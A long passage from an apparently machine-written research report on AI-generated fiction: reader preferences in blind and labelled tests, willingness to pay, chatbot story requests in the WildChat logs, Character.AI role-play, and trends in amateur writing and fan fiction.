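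Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, offer an explanation for why these tests disagree. They combined five earlier collections of human and AI stories, 1,471 texts in all, with the scores that 101 readers had given them. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone, and then estimated how much each feature mattered to each reader. The underlying idea is that

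a reader's score for a story = Σ (weight the reader gives a feature × amount of that feature in the story)

although in practice the researchers used a more flexible statistical model.

Suppose an AI story scores 9 for readability and 4 for how well it develops its theme, while a human story scores 5 and 8. A reader who gives readability a weight of 0.8 and theme 0.2 scores the AI story 8.0 and the human one 5.6. A reader with the opposite weights scores them 5.0 and 7.4. If a panel has equal numbers of each, both stories average 6.5, and the researchers will report a tie even though every reader has a clear favourite.

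Marco and colleagues found two broad groups. One, mostly ordinary readers, cared more about readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhetorical variety and the emotional course of the story. But 68 of the 101 readers were business students scoring film synopses, and the critics had read different collections of texts, so some of the difference may come from what each group read. The test with 50 authors is better evidence of a real split because both groups judged the same passages.

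A difference in taste between experts and general readers matters for the forecast that readers will abandon human authors, because general readers buy most of the books, while experts award prizes and write reviews. If general readers like ordinary chatbot prose as much as human prose, novelists could lose sales to it even if critics object.

### Whole stories

*The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports a public test that the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran with eight complete, very short stories about a demon. ChatGPT wrote four of them. The other four were by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them. Around 3,000 people guessed who wrote the first story, and 1,129 rated the last. On average, readers rated the AI stories higher, and their guesses about who wrote each story were no better than chance.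 In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall.

Lawrence calls the test unscientific and points out that all four authors mainly write long novels. The AI's victory is limited because they rarely use the form tested. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers* argues that the human stories were weak and that Hobb probably had no good ideas for the theme.

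A larger test gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories to read, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that readers often rated the AI stories higher. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) found a modest preference for two ChatGPT-4o stories over one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia, but had only 20 readers. The main weakness of both tests is that they used at most three stories of each kind, too few to represent all human or AI fiction however many people read them.

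Longer works should be harder for AI. Elkins argues that a good plot has to surprise readers and then seem inevitable when they look back. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted clues about Wickham's evasiveness. A model that writes one word after another can easily produce a surprising scene, but it must also have prepared for that scene many chapters earlier. This fits Lawrence's account, in another 2025 post, of reading an AI-written book that someone had misrepresented to him. Page by page it "wasn't terrible", but as a whole it was awful, because it repeated itself and lost track of its plot.

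Elkins's research group is making one of the first attempts to evaluate complete AI novels. In its preliminary findings, the same model writes very different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organise the work. A poor novel from a single request is therefore weak evidence of what a patient user could get from the same model.

Keen readers also preferred human work in a test with longer texts. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) recruited 15 people who read between 12 and 120 books a year and gave them human and AI translations of the same literary excerpts. They first read each excerpt straight through and later compared the two versions piece by piece. The readers found the AI translations acceptable but preferred the human ones. Since both versions told the same story, plot can't explain the preference. Fifteen readers are too few to represent all keen readers,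 although each read far more than participants in most of the other tests.

A blind test that compares one human passage with one AI passage can't detect sameness across AI stories. *StoryScope* (2026) compared human stories with those that five language models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. The models made similar choices about plot, character and structure, and these differed from people's choices. A program could still reliably tell the human and AI stories apart after the researchers had edited them to remove differences in style. The sameness of AI stories matters most to people who read dozens of novels a year, since even a reader who likes one AI story may tire of them after reading several.

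Stories from newer models are better but still uneven. The essayist Gwern, a judge in a 2026 contest for AI fiction, wrote of the best entries, "I am not upset to have spent my time reading them". Gwern thought that careful editing could make them worth rereading, according to The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*. But the judges knew that AI had written the entries, and the praise was only for the best of many, so it is weak evidence of how such stories would do in a blind test.

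Most of the blind tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and late-2026 models would probably do better. The judges were also unusual readers, either volunteers who enjoy quizzes or people paid to finish every passage, and they could not abandon a dull one. Novels depend on readers wanting to continue, which forced choices between excerpts don't measure.

### What happens when readers see a label

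To isolate the effect of an AI label, researchers show people the same text but vary what they say about its author. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 such experiments with 27,491 participants. On average, people rated a piece of writing 6.2% lower if they believed AI had written it, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. Ratings also fell when people believed AI had only helped a human author.

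The penalty was clearer in some experiments than in others. In an early experiment with poems and short prose pieces, the label did not reliably change ratings of creativity or quality, according to the study's online appendix. Later experiments with stories found clear penalties, though those for creativity and enjoyment were smaller when the characters were aliens rather than people. Similarly, in a 2024 study by Appel, Malecki and colleagues, an AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present day but had less effect on science fiction. Perhaps readers expect a machine to know little about human life, and so mind the label less when a story is about something else.

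Raj and colleagues tried to remove the penalty for the AI label by describing the AI as highly capable or giving it a name and a gender, but neither worked reliably. Raj told PsyPost that the result was "really sticky" (*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*).

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no statistically significant effect of author labels, which seems to contradict these results, but the study was too small to detect a modest penalty. In the study, 254 Americans each read one of two 200-word stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none. The two labelled groups had about 80 people each, so the margin of error on the gap between them is about 0.44 points, and the true effect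 of Claude's name could be anything from a loss of 0.64 points to a gain of 0.24. That range includes a penalty of 6.2%, which would be about 0.29 points.

The label had a much larger effect on how hard people thought the author had worked. They guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write if it had a human name on it and six minutes if it had Claude's. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more. Readers may be rewarding perceived effort, but they might also assume that a story they enjoyed took a long time to write.

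Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it, while AI enthusiasts showed little or no such reluctance. Afterwards, 14% of the original participants couldn't say who the supposed author was, although they had seen the name just before reading. Readers would be even more likely to miss a small notice on a book's sales page.

### Would readers pay less?

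Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured what people would give up to finish a story, since readers sacrifice nothing by giving it a lower score. They asked GPT-4 to write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants first read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, and the rest assumed it was Brown's.

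The researchers interrupted the story just as the professor began to reply to a student's email. They asked each person how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing work they would do, to read the ending. A computer then drew a price at random, and anyone whose offer was at least that high paid the drawn price and read on. This gave people a reason to answer honestly. Someone who valued the ending at 20 cents but offered only 10 would miss it if the price came out at 15. If they offered more than 20, they might pay more than the ending was worth to them.

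People who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average rating from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. But the amount of money they offered differed by only 0.2 cents, and the researchers could rule out a drop of more than 0.18 standard deviations. They also offered almost the same amount of work and spent only about 2% less time reading.

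Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would have paid more for AI writing. Of those who valued human writing more, 81% said it was more meaningful and 64% said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Yet these people offered about as much for the ending when they thought AI had written the story as when they thought Brown had. Surveys that ask people whether they would buy AI books may therefore overstate how many would refuse.

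The experiment doesn't show that readers would buy a labelled AI novel. Participants had already read half the story, and curiosity about an ending can outweigh doubts about its author. The decision that matters most to novelists is which book someone starts. The stakes were also only a few cents, and nobody else saw what people chose. Someone buying a novel as a gift or for a book club may care more about who wrote it.

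These results make the two-tier market that some novelists expect less certain. Human-written novels can sell for more only if enough readers act on the preference that a third of them express. Lawrence says he will never read AI fiction for pleasure, even though AI outscored the human authors in his own test. Readers like him might sustain a premium market, but nobody has measured how many there are.

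### Books that carry no label

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured readers' preference for AI text and how much an AI label reduces it in one experiment. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and asked GPT-4 to rewrite the incident in the same styles. Then 556 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the style.

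| What readers saw | Chose the AI passage |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% |

Correct labels reduced the AI passages' share of choices by 7.5 percentage points, which eliminated their lead. When the researchers swapped the labels, the share rose by 6.2 points. Readers therefore slightly preferred the AI passages, but their preference for the idea of a human author was a little stronger. The human label may have had an unfair advantage because it named Queneau, a celebrated writer, while the other named GPT-4.

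Most machine-written books on Amazon are sold in conditions closer to those in the first row, since shoppers see no AI label and usually see what looks like a human author's name. Readers seem to assume that unlabelled text took some human work. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers guessed that the story with no named author had taken 75 minutes to write, compared with six minutes for Claude.

Authors who disclose that they used AI would lose sales. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, AI passages won 553 of every 1,000 comparisons without labels but only 478 with correct labels, or 14% fewer. Participants were choosing the better match for a style, not buying a novel, so the loss in sales could be larger or smaller. Still, the risk of losing sales gives authors a clear reason not to disclose AI use, and none of the authors who used AI in the Amazon sales study disclosed it.

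*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) warns that readers who believe a person wrote an AI-generated text may think less of that person when they find out. Suspicion of AI use can also hurt authors who never used it. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the human passages won 44.7% of comparisons without labels but only 38.5% when the researchers falsely labelled them as AI. Schemes that certify human authorship are partly meant to protect such writers.

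Language models also show this prejudice, so asking a chatbot which books are worth reading won't remove it. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 models, which chose the AI passages 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The difference between correct and swapped labels was about two and a half times the difference for people.

Readers who care about authorship can increasingly check for themselves whether AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that the best general-purpose models, given a simple prompt, now recognise AI prose about as well as the detector Pangram does. But the version of Pangram used in the test with 50 authors missed nearly all the passages written by fine-tuned models. If current detectors also miss such text, readers will be able to avoid ordinary chatbot prose but not the fine-tuned prose that even trained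 readers preferred.

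## People who generate fiction for themselves

People who want machine-written fiction can ask a chatbot for a story instead of buying one. Chat logs are the best evidence of who does this, but AI companies keep most of them private.

### Half a million conversations

Between April 2023 and May 2024, the Allen Institute for AI ran two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models. One used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice that the institute could publish their conversations. The first release of the resulting collection, WildChat, has over a million conversations, about half of them in English.

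For *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh examined the 573,453 English conversations. A search for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" picked out 35% of them. But "script" can also mean a computer program, and many requests for fiction contain none of these words. So the researchers excluded conversations that were obviously about things like coding or job applications, and had a language model read the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation. The model labelled a conversation as fiction if the user wanted anything imaginative or speculative, including role-play and questions such as "What if Arya was a Lady?" (Arya is a character in *Game of Thrones*).

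The model labelled 195,271 conversations (34%) as fiction. The researchers also labelled 300 conversations by hand. By their judgement, 97% of the conversations that the model labelled as fiction were fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction.

In about 49% of the fiction conversations, users asked for fan fiction, which borrows characters or settings from existing works. 27% of the conversations were sexually explicit, including some of the fan fiction. The true explicit share is probably higher, because the model flagged only 69% of the explicit conversations in the hand-labelled sample. Of the conversations it flagged, 84% were explicit. Adjusting for both errors gives 27% × 0.84 ÷ 0.69, or about 33%.

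### A few people ask for most of it

Two percent of the users who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that there were about 10,000 users, so this 2% is at most about 200 people. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction dropped from 34% to 7.1%.

Both figures can be right. Suppose 99 people have one conversation each, and six of them ask for a story. The hundredth person has 42 conversations and asks for a story every time. Fiction then makes up 48 of 141 conversations, or 34%, but only seven of the 100 people ask for a story.

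Even 7.1% may be too high for chatbot users in general. People who find a chatbot on Hugging Face are probably more technically minded than most. The service was also free, had looser limits than an ordinary account and did not require a name. That would have suited anyone who wanted a lot of stories or didn't want erotica in their ChatGPT history.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger WildChat release and identified 275,635 requests for stories, or 10.8% of the English prompts it classified. A hand check found that only 78% of the model's story-request labels were correct, which suggests a true share nearer 8.4%. The study counted individual prompts and used a narrower definition than the earlier one, so the drop from 34% doesn't mean people lost interest.

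OpenAI's records suggest that fiction is a small part of what people do with ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations. Only 0.4% of them were games and role-play, De Vynck reports in *ChatGPT's most searched*. Writing of every kind made up 28.1%. That includes editing at 10.6% and personal writing, such as emails, at 8%, according to TechSpot, and translation at 4.5%. The remaining 5% or so covers fiction, summaries and arguments.

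Even 5% would add up to very little reading per person. In mid-2025 more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and they sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day. If 5% of those messages had asked for fiction, and each reply had been 450 words long, the median for stories in WildChat, the average user would have read

2.5 billion × 0.05 × 450 ÷ 700 million ≈ 80 words a day

which takes about 20 seconds. Americans read for pleasure for an average of 16 minutes a day. If replies were four times as long, the figure would still be under a minute and a half. Fiction from ChatGPT therefore can't have replaced much of the public's reading by 2025, although it could have replaced a lot for a few people. OpenAI may also have counted some stories under other headings. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotica at all, even though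 people plainly ask for it.

Many people may not know that AI can write fiction for them. For *To Prompt or Not to Prompt* (*Comunicar*, 2026), Jerrentrup and Villalba surveyed 65 media-savvy students at a German university in June 2025. A third knew that AI could write fiction to their specifications, and about half of those would consider trying it, but none of the 65 had. The sample was small and came from one university. Even if it had been random, the true share who had tried it could have been as high as about 4.5%.

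### One story, thousands of times

The heaviest user in WildChat returned for months to a story set in the world of *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, a 2017 video game. In most versions, the character Natsuki goes into labour unexpectedly. The user would write a page of dialogue, stop mid-sentence, and let the model finish the scene. The user then started again with the same or nearly the same prompt, thousands of times.

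Gupta and colleagues call such people "infinite story demanders" and distinguish them from "story cyclers", who also ask for many versions of a story but then move on to another. One cycler had more than 900 conversations over eleven months. In dozens of them, a news editor called Meredith Lexington travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. The user specified the plot, the name of Meredith's school and the purchase of a scarf, but left the dialogue to the model with the instruction "Add some dialogues".

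To measure this habit, the researchers sorted each user's opening prompts into groups of near-duplicates and calculated

repetition rate = 1 − (number of groups ÷ number of fiction conversations)

The top 2% of users averaged 69%, which is the score of someone whose 100 conversations fall into 31 groups. The ten heaviest users averaged 85%, and everyone with at least two fiction conversations averaged 42%. Part of this difference comes from the formula, which caps the score at 50% for a person with two conversations and at 99.9% for a person with a thousand. Asking for the same story again seems to be common among light users too.

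Some users repeat a prompt because the first result disappointed them. The Natsuki user sometimes pasted part of a reply into the next prompt, as if they had finally got a version they liked. Others may enjoy the variations. People also return to the same books repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues cite Karl Berglund's study of audiobook records, in which one listener played Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* trilogy over and over, for an average of more than five hours a day.

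Deshmukh and colleagues traced how users revise their prompts by linking each one to the most similar earlier version. Half of the chains and branches contained three prompts or fewer, but the largest contained 1,811. Users changed the plot more than anything else. Among people who asked for both explicit and other stories, the explicit ones went through 1.78 times as many versions. The gap remained large among stories that the model never refused to write, so refusals don't explain it.

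A user can spend hours revising a story and still get one that reads much like other people's. Deshmukh and colleagues compared the first and last stories in 600 sets of revisions and found that the vocabulary of the last was only slightly more distinctive.

### A reader who is also the writer

Gupta and colleagues argue that these users merge the roles of reader and writer, which fiction has always kept apart. Fan fiction and self-publishing had already given readers more power over authors, through comments on unfinished stories, detailed tags for finding exactly what they want, and payment by the page. A chatbot removes the author altogether, leaving a "solipsistic reader-writer" who directs a story and then reads it without involving anyone else.

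The researchers think something important may be lost when people generate fiction for themselves. They quote the literary scholar Mark McGurl, who argues that people read novels partly to encounter an author whose mind is independent of theirs. Chatbots strongly tend to give users what they ask for. The researchers compare the habit to pornography, even when the stories have no sexual content, because both offer instant, repetitive and highly specific gratification with little human contact.

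These people write less than the term "reader-writer" suggests. The median opening prompt was 103 words long and the average reply 385, so users supplied about a fifth of the text. The writer Ted Chiang has argued that someone who prompts a model makes very few of the choices that art requires. Gupta and colleagues reply that fan-fiction readers may care mainly about the large choices, such as who falls in love with whom. If so, these users are more like customers placing a detailed order than like novelists.

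The word "solipsistic" also goes beyond the evidence, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The logs show that no human author was involved, but not whether anyone else read the result. Some users may have posted their stories online, read them aloud to friends or used them to prepare for a tabletop game.

Jerrentrup and Villalba also worry about isolation. Besides their survey, they held group interviews with nearly 20 media students and creators, and spent several months generating fiction themselves. They see benefits for individuals. One interviewee imagined ordering a thriller that taught readers about women's lives in a particular colonial period, and someone who had witnessed a terrible motorway accident could ask for a story without motorways. But they expect most people to keep asking for what they already like, and to have fewer stories in common with others. Nearly all the interviewees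 were concerned about loneliness.

These are mostly predictions by people who had little experience of generating fiction for themselves, and the study relies heavily on comparisons with social media, so it can't show that the habit makes anyone lonely. Jerrentrup and Villalba don't expect authors to disappear, because people want someone to admire.

### Role-play apps

OpenAI's figure of 0.4% leaves out people who role-play on dedicated apps. The best known is Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, many of them created by other users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) reports that it had over 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the site, according to the company. A co-founder has put the average at about two hours.

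Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official group on Discord, a chat service. Half were aged 13 to 17, 61.9% were female or non-binary, and 59% had created characters of their own. Members used the characters to make up stories, find comfort and explore their identities. People who join such a group are probably keener than average, so these figures don't describe all 20 million Character.AI users.

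Seventy-five minutes a day is far more than most young people spend reading. Americans aged 15 to 24 read for pleasure for about ten minutes a day, so a typical young user who gave up reading altogether would free just 13% of the time needed for the app. The rest must come from something else, such as games, videos, homework or sleep. But for a teenager who used to read for an hour every evening, the app could replace all of that reading.

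Users' descriptions make role-play sound more like a game than a book. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) analyses Reddit posts about Character.AI. One fan of anime and *Dungeons & Dragons* called the site "a godsend" for role-players, and another user liked not knowing what the chatbots would say. But some used the site to develop stories they were writing.

### Does it count as literary reading?

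Someone who asks an AI for a short story and reads it for pleasure is doing literary reading by the usual definition, since the National Endowment for the Arts' survey question about novels and short stories doesn't require a human author. A role-play chat is harder to classify because the user improvises half of it, and a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*, which also tells an improvised story, isn't usually counted as reading.

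Researchers would do best to report generated stories separately, as the Endowment does with audiobooks. Time diaries could easily miss this reading, because they would probably count "I was on ChatGPT" as computer use. If many people switched from novels to generated stories, the diaries would show a fall in reading even if those people read as much fiction as before.

So far, few people seem to read generated fiction in such quantities. The Meredith Lexington user, an exceptionally heavy one, had 900 conversations in eleven months. If each contained one reply of average length, they came to about 350,000 words, or roughly four ordinary novels. Longer conversations would raise the total, but about a fifth of American adults read ten or more books a year. WildChat's early models wrote short replies, and current ones can write much longer stories, so heavy users today may read far more.

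### What it might replace

Fan fiction written by people is the kind of writing most likely to lose readers, since about half of the fiction requests in WildChat were for something similar. A chatbot can supply a story about any pair of characters at once, while a human author may take weeks to write the next chapter. In April 2025 a fan-fiction author complained on Reddit that a devoted reader had been putting each new instalment into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one, because the reader didn't want to wait two weeks for it. The reader used the chatbot in addition to the real story, but the author was still hurt, and authors who write for free can easily stop.

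Books look less exposed to replacement by generated fiction. The works that appeared most often in WildChat's fiction were three video games and the manga series *Naruto*, though a few heavy users account for much of that. Some users may not have been readers. Gupta and colleagues cite a Reddit post titled "I enjoy neither writing nor reading. I'm also extremely addicted to ai story generators". Generated fiction can't be replacing novels for this person, and may even have increased how much they read.

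Most people who try generating fiction don't seem to become addicted. In the data that Deshmukh and colleagues used, the typical internet address sent only two requests for stories. That is what one would expect if people tried generated fiction a few times and then went back to what they did before. But some may have moved to another chatbot, and the logs don't include their other reading.

Chat logs alone can't show what people would have done with their time if they hadn't been generating fiction. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), for example, breaks down ChatGPT messages up to September 2026 by topic and user age, which doesn't answer that question. Researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they took up generated fiction, and record their books, fan fiction and games as well.

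Character.AI made such a study possible when it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. If role-play had been displacing books, teenagers who lost access should have started to read more than similar teenagers who had never used the app. British teenagers' enjoyment of reading did rise a few months later, but the survey doesn't test this because it didn't separate Character.AI users from everyone else. Some of those who lost access will also have switched to another chatbot.

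An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could recruit several hundred regular readers of romance or fan fiction, give a random half of them a good story generator for six months, and compare how much time the two groups spend reading books. If people with the generator used it for 30 minutes a day and read books for 25 minutes less than the other group, most of that time would have come from books. If they read books for only three minutes less, most of it would have come from other activities.

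## People who write for pleasure

A common reply to the forecast that human writing will end is that people who write because they enjoy it, or to find out what they think, lose nothing when machines produce more text. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for a story, a person who writes for pleasure wants to spend time writing the story as well as to have it, and a chatbot can provide only the finished story.

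### Writing for its own sake

In *‘I come not to praise AI but to bury it’*, an essay for the news site Scroll.in, the novelist Aishwarya Jha (2026) argues that asking whether ChatGPT can write as well as a human author misses the point, "because the point of writing, after all, is to write". She compares writers who let a model do the work to someone who orders a pizza, customises the toppings and claims to be a chef. A fiction writer in The Wire likewise says that without delight in the process "none of us would be writing".

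Other writers value what they learn from writing. The poet Meghan O'Rourke, quoted in Truthdig, says her writing gets somewhere surprising only if she stays uncertain long enough to discover what she had failed to understand. Leslie thinks a first draft is painful because thinking hard is painful. Jha plots her books carefully, but says some of her best characters and twists came to her while she was writing. These writers would get none of this from a model's finished text, even if it were better than their own.

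Truthdig criticizes essays like O'Rourke's for defending human writers by listing human failings, such as doubt and error. This is a fair objection to the view that struggle makes human writing superior, but it doesn't address the claim that a person gains something by working out a thought.

These are all published writers, who may want to present their work as a calling. Schoolchildren have less reason to do so, but many give similar answers. Among British 8- to 18-year-olds who wrote at least once a month, 48.7% did so to be creative, 37% to relax and 31.4% because it made them feel happy, according to the National Literacy Trust's *Children and young people's writing in 2025* (2025). In the charity's next survey, about 20% said they wrote a diary or journal on paper (National Literacy Trust, 2026), and most diaries have no readers who could switch to AI-generated text.

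The argument is weaker for people who like writing only a little more than their other pastimes. Suppose an evening of writing is worth $20 to an amateur, with $15 coming from the writing itself and $5 from readers' comments, while watching a film is worth $18. If half the readers leave, the evening of writing is worth only $17.50, and the amateur watches the film instead, even though most of the reward came from the writing itself.

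### Art as a series of choices

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024) that art results from making many choices, and that a person who lets a model write gives up most of them. He estimates that a writer makes roughly one choice per word, so someone who prompts a model with 100 words to get a 10,000-word story has made about 1% of the story's choices. The model can fill in the rest by averaging what other writers have done, which Chiang expects to make the story bland, or by imitating one writer, which he expects to make it derivative.

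People can also make choices by rejecting what a model offers. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and kept 20 for an exhibition. Chiang accepts that someone with very fine control over an image generator could deserve to be called an artist. But he doubts that AI companies want to build a tool that takes as much effort as writing a novel, since they attract customers by promising a lot of output for little work.

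Two critics replied to Chiang within a week. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, argued that AI art is real, though not revolutionary. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, objected that nothing in the technology rules out good art, and was puzzled that models so capable at other things were still bad at poetry. Chiang called chatbot fiction "terrible" in 2024, but general readers in the blind tests have often preferred short examples of it to human work, which supports the critics on quality.

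If the pleasure of writing comes from making choices, a person who leaves 99% of them to a model misses most of it, however good the story is. This holds even if Chiang's claim about quality is wrong.

### Does it matter that a person wrote it?

Years before ChatGPT, Tony Tulathimutte (2016) questioned whether readers need a human author in *Proposals Toward the End of Writing*. He takes up Jorge Luis Borges's idea of a library that contains every possible combination of letters, and so every possible book. He argues that even a book from such a library is a product of human intention by the time it reaches a reader, because somebody had to pick it out. Writers have always passed on stories that weren't their own, through oral retelling, adaptation and even plagiarism, and readers enjoyed them anyway. A book without an author would also free readers from the habit of searching novels for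 the novelist's secrets.

Borges rejected generated writing. In a passage that Tulathimutte quotes, he says a book is more than an arrangement of words because it is also a dialogue with its reader. But this partly supports the case for generated writing, because if a book's meaning depends so much on how people read it, they might have the same dialogue with a text that nobody wrote.

Tulathimutte's point about selection is less convincing now, because a person who uploads 200 machine-written novels in a year has chosen very little and leaves the selecting to readers. The rest of his challenge still stands. Defenders of human writing often treat the pleasure of writing and readers' demand for human work as a single issue. An amateur who fully accepted the rest of his challenge could still write happily, but couldn't assume that readers will always want a book by a person.

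### How many adults write

About 7% of American adults write creatively, and the share has barely changed in decades. *By All Means, the Arts* (Pelz, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from the National Endowment for the Arts' survey.

| Share of US adults, in the past year | 2002 | 2008 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did creative writing | 7.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 6.9% |
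| Took a creative writing class | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Gardened | 47.3% | 22.4% | 36.0% | 37.3% | 39.9% |

The 2008 dip is probably a mistake. Gardening, sewing and pottery also fell by half or more that year and then recovered, which is hard to believe of so many hobbies at once. This would happen if interviewers asked only half the sample these questions and analysts then divided by the whole sample. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Creative Writing*, which uses the same survey, puts the share of adults who write at 6% to 7% throughout 1982–2022. Adults under 25 were always the most likely to write.

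A change in the survey question could hide a small decline. Until 2008, interviewers asked about creative writing not done for school or work, but since 2012 they have asked about creative writing of any kind. The later figures may therefore include some students and copywriters who never write for fun.

The 2022 figure represents about 17 million people, and hardly any of them can have been publishing novels. Bowker counted about 517,000 adult fiction titles in 2025, including self-published ones. Even if a different American had written each one, those writers would be only 3% of the 17 million. Some of the others publish poems or stories elsewhere, but most seem to write without publishing a book.

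The number of readers per writer has fallen. In 2002, 45.1% of U.S. adults read a novel or short story and 7.0% did creative writing, or 6.4 readers for every writer. By 2022 the shares were 37.6% and 6.9%, or 5.4 readers for every writer. So reading can decline while writing holds steady, even without AI. The 2022 survey predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether AI has changed how many adults write.

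### Children's enjoyment of writing

Figures from after 2022 are available for British children, and they are much less reassuring. This table combines the National Literacy Trust's reports with press accounts of its earlier surveys. The 2010 figure comes from Nation.Cymru's *Only around one in four children enjoy writing in their spare time* (2025), the 2015 and 2016 figures from *Call to boost children's writing for pleasure*, and the 2023 figures from Tes' *Children’s writing at ‘crisis point’, experts warn* and Educate Magazine's *Less than three in ten young people enjoy writing*.

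| Ages 8–18, in their free time | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoy writing | 46.8% | 45% | 51% | 34.6% | 28.7% | 26.6% | 28.7% |
| Write something daily | n/a | n/a | n/a | 19.3% | 11.1% | 10.4% | 11.9% |

Most of the decline came before chatbots could have had much effect. Enjoyment fell by about 16 points between 2016 and 2023, and another eight points by 2025. If the 2023 survey took place early in the year, as later ones did, ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time.

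The decline sped up, from about 2.3 points a year before 2023 to four points a year afterwards. Most of the extra drop came in 2024, when reading also fell suddenly, and a change in the survey could explain part of both falls. But daily writing fell by 42% that year, compared with 27% for daily reading, so something may have affected writing more than reading.

Differences between age groups are better evidence, and they suggest that AI did not cause the changes in enjoyment of writing. In 2025 enjoyment fell most among primary-school children, by six percentage points, although teenagers are more likely to use chatbots. In 2026 it rose most among 14- to 16-year-olds, from 21.4% to 25%. Teenagers still enjoy writing less than any other age group, so their figure had more room to rise.

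Poorer children in Britain are more likely to enjoy writing than better-off children. In 2026, 32% of pupils who receive free school meals enjoyed it, compared with 27.5% of other pupils. Those who receive free school meals were also more likely to write every day. Writing for fun doesn't seem to be turning into the habit of an educated minority, as reading may be, at least among British children.

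### Fan fiction keeps growing

The Archive of Our Own (AO3) is the largest public record of amateur writing. It is a free non-profit site where fans post stories and other works based on existing books, films and games, and nobody earns money from posting there. *The Archive of Our Own and the Stakes of Publishing Fanfiction* (Boyd, 2020) gives totals from before ChatGPT. The other totals come from the site's own announcements, including those for 2014 and for 2024 and 2025 (AO3, 2025).

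| Date | Works on the site | New works per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | 1 million | n/a |
| Late 2020 | almost 7 million | about 0.9 million |
| May 2024 | 13 million | about 1.8 million |
| May 2025 | 15 million | 2 million |
| June 2026 | 17.8 million | about 2.6 million |

AO3's growth was already speeding up before ChatGPT, partly because of the pandemic, and it has not slowed since. Registered users rose from just over three million in 2020 to 11 million in June 2026, when the site was gaining about 250,000 a month (AO3, 2026). Daily page views ranged from about 35 million to 58 million in 2020 (AO3, 2021). The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs the site, counted 34 billion page views in 2024, or about 93 million a day, and says traffic rose again in 2025.

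The totals don't separate out machine-written stories, so these could account for some of the new works. Even if they made up the whole increase since the early 2020s, people would still be posting about 1.8 million works a year, as many as before. The totals also include older stories that volunteers move from other websites. The Organization for Transformative Works (2026) completed nine such transfers in 2025.

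These figures can't show how fans treat a story once they learn that a model wrote it. To find out, researchers could run a detector on a random sample of works from before and after November 2022, then compare how many comments the human-written and machine-written ones received. They would also need to survey fans, because comments on a story that everyone thinks a person wrote reveal little about attitudes to AI.

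### Do amateurs want readers?

Fan-fiction writers want readers, even though they write without pay. AO3's *10 Million Users!* (2026) calls the exchange of creations and ideas between fans a cornerstone of fan culture, and the site lets authors dedicate a story to someone as a gift, perhaps for a birthday. A machine-written story would make a poor gift, for the reason Chiang gives when he discusses a Google advertisement in which a father uses AI to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. A child's fan letter matters because the child meant it, and nobody expects it to be eloquent.

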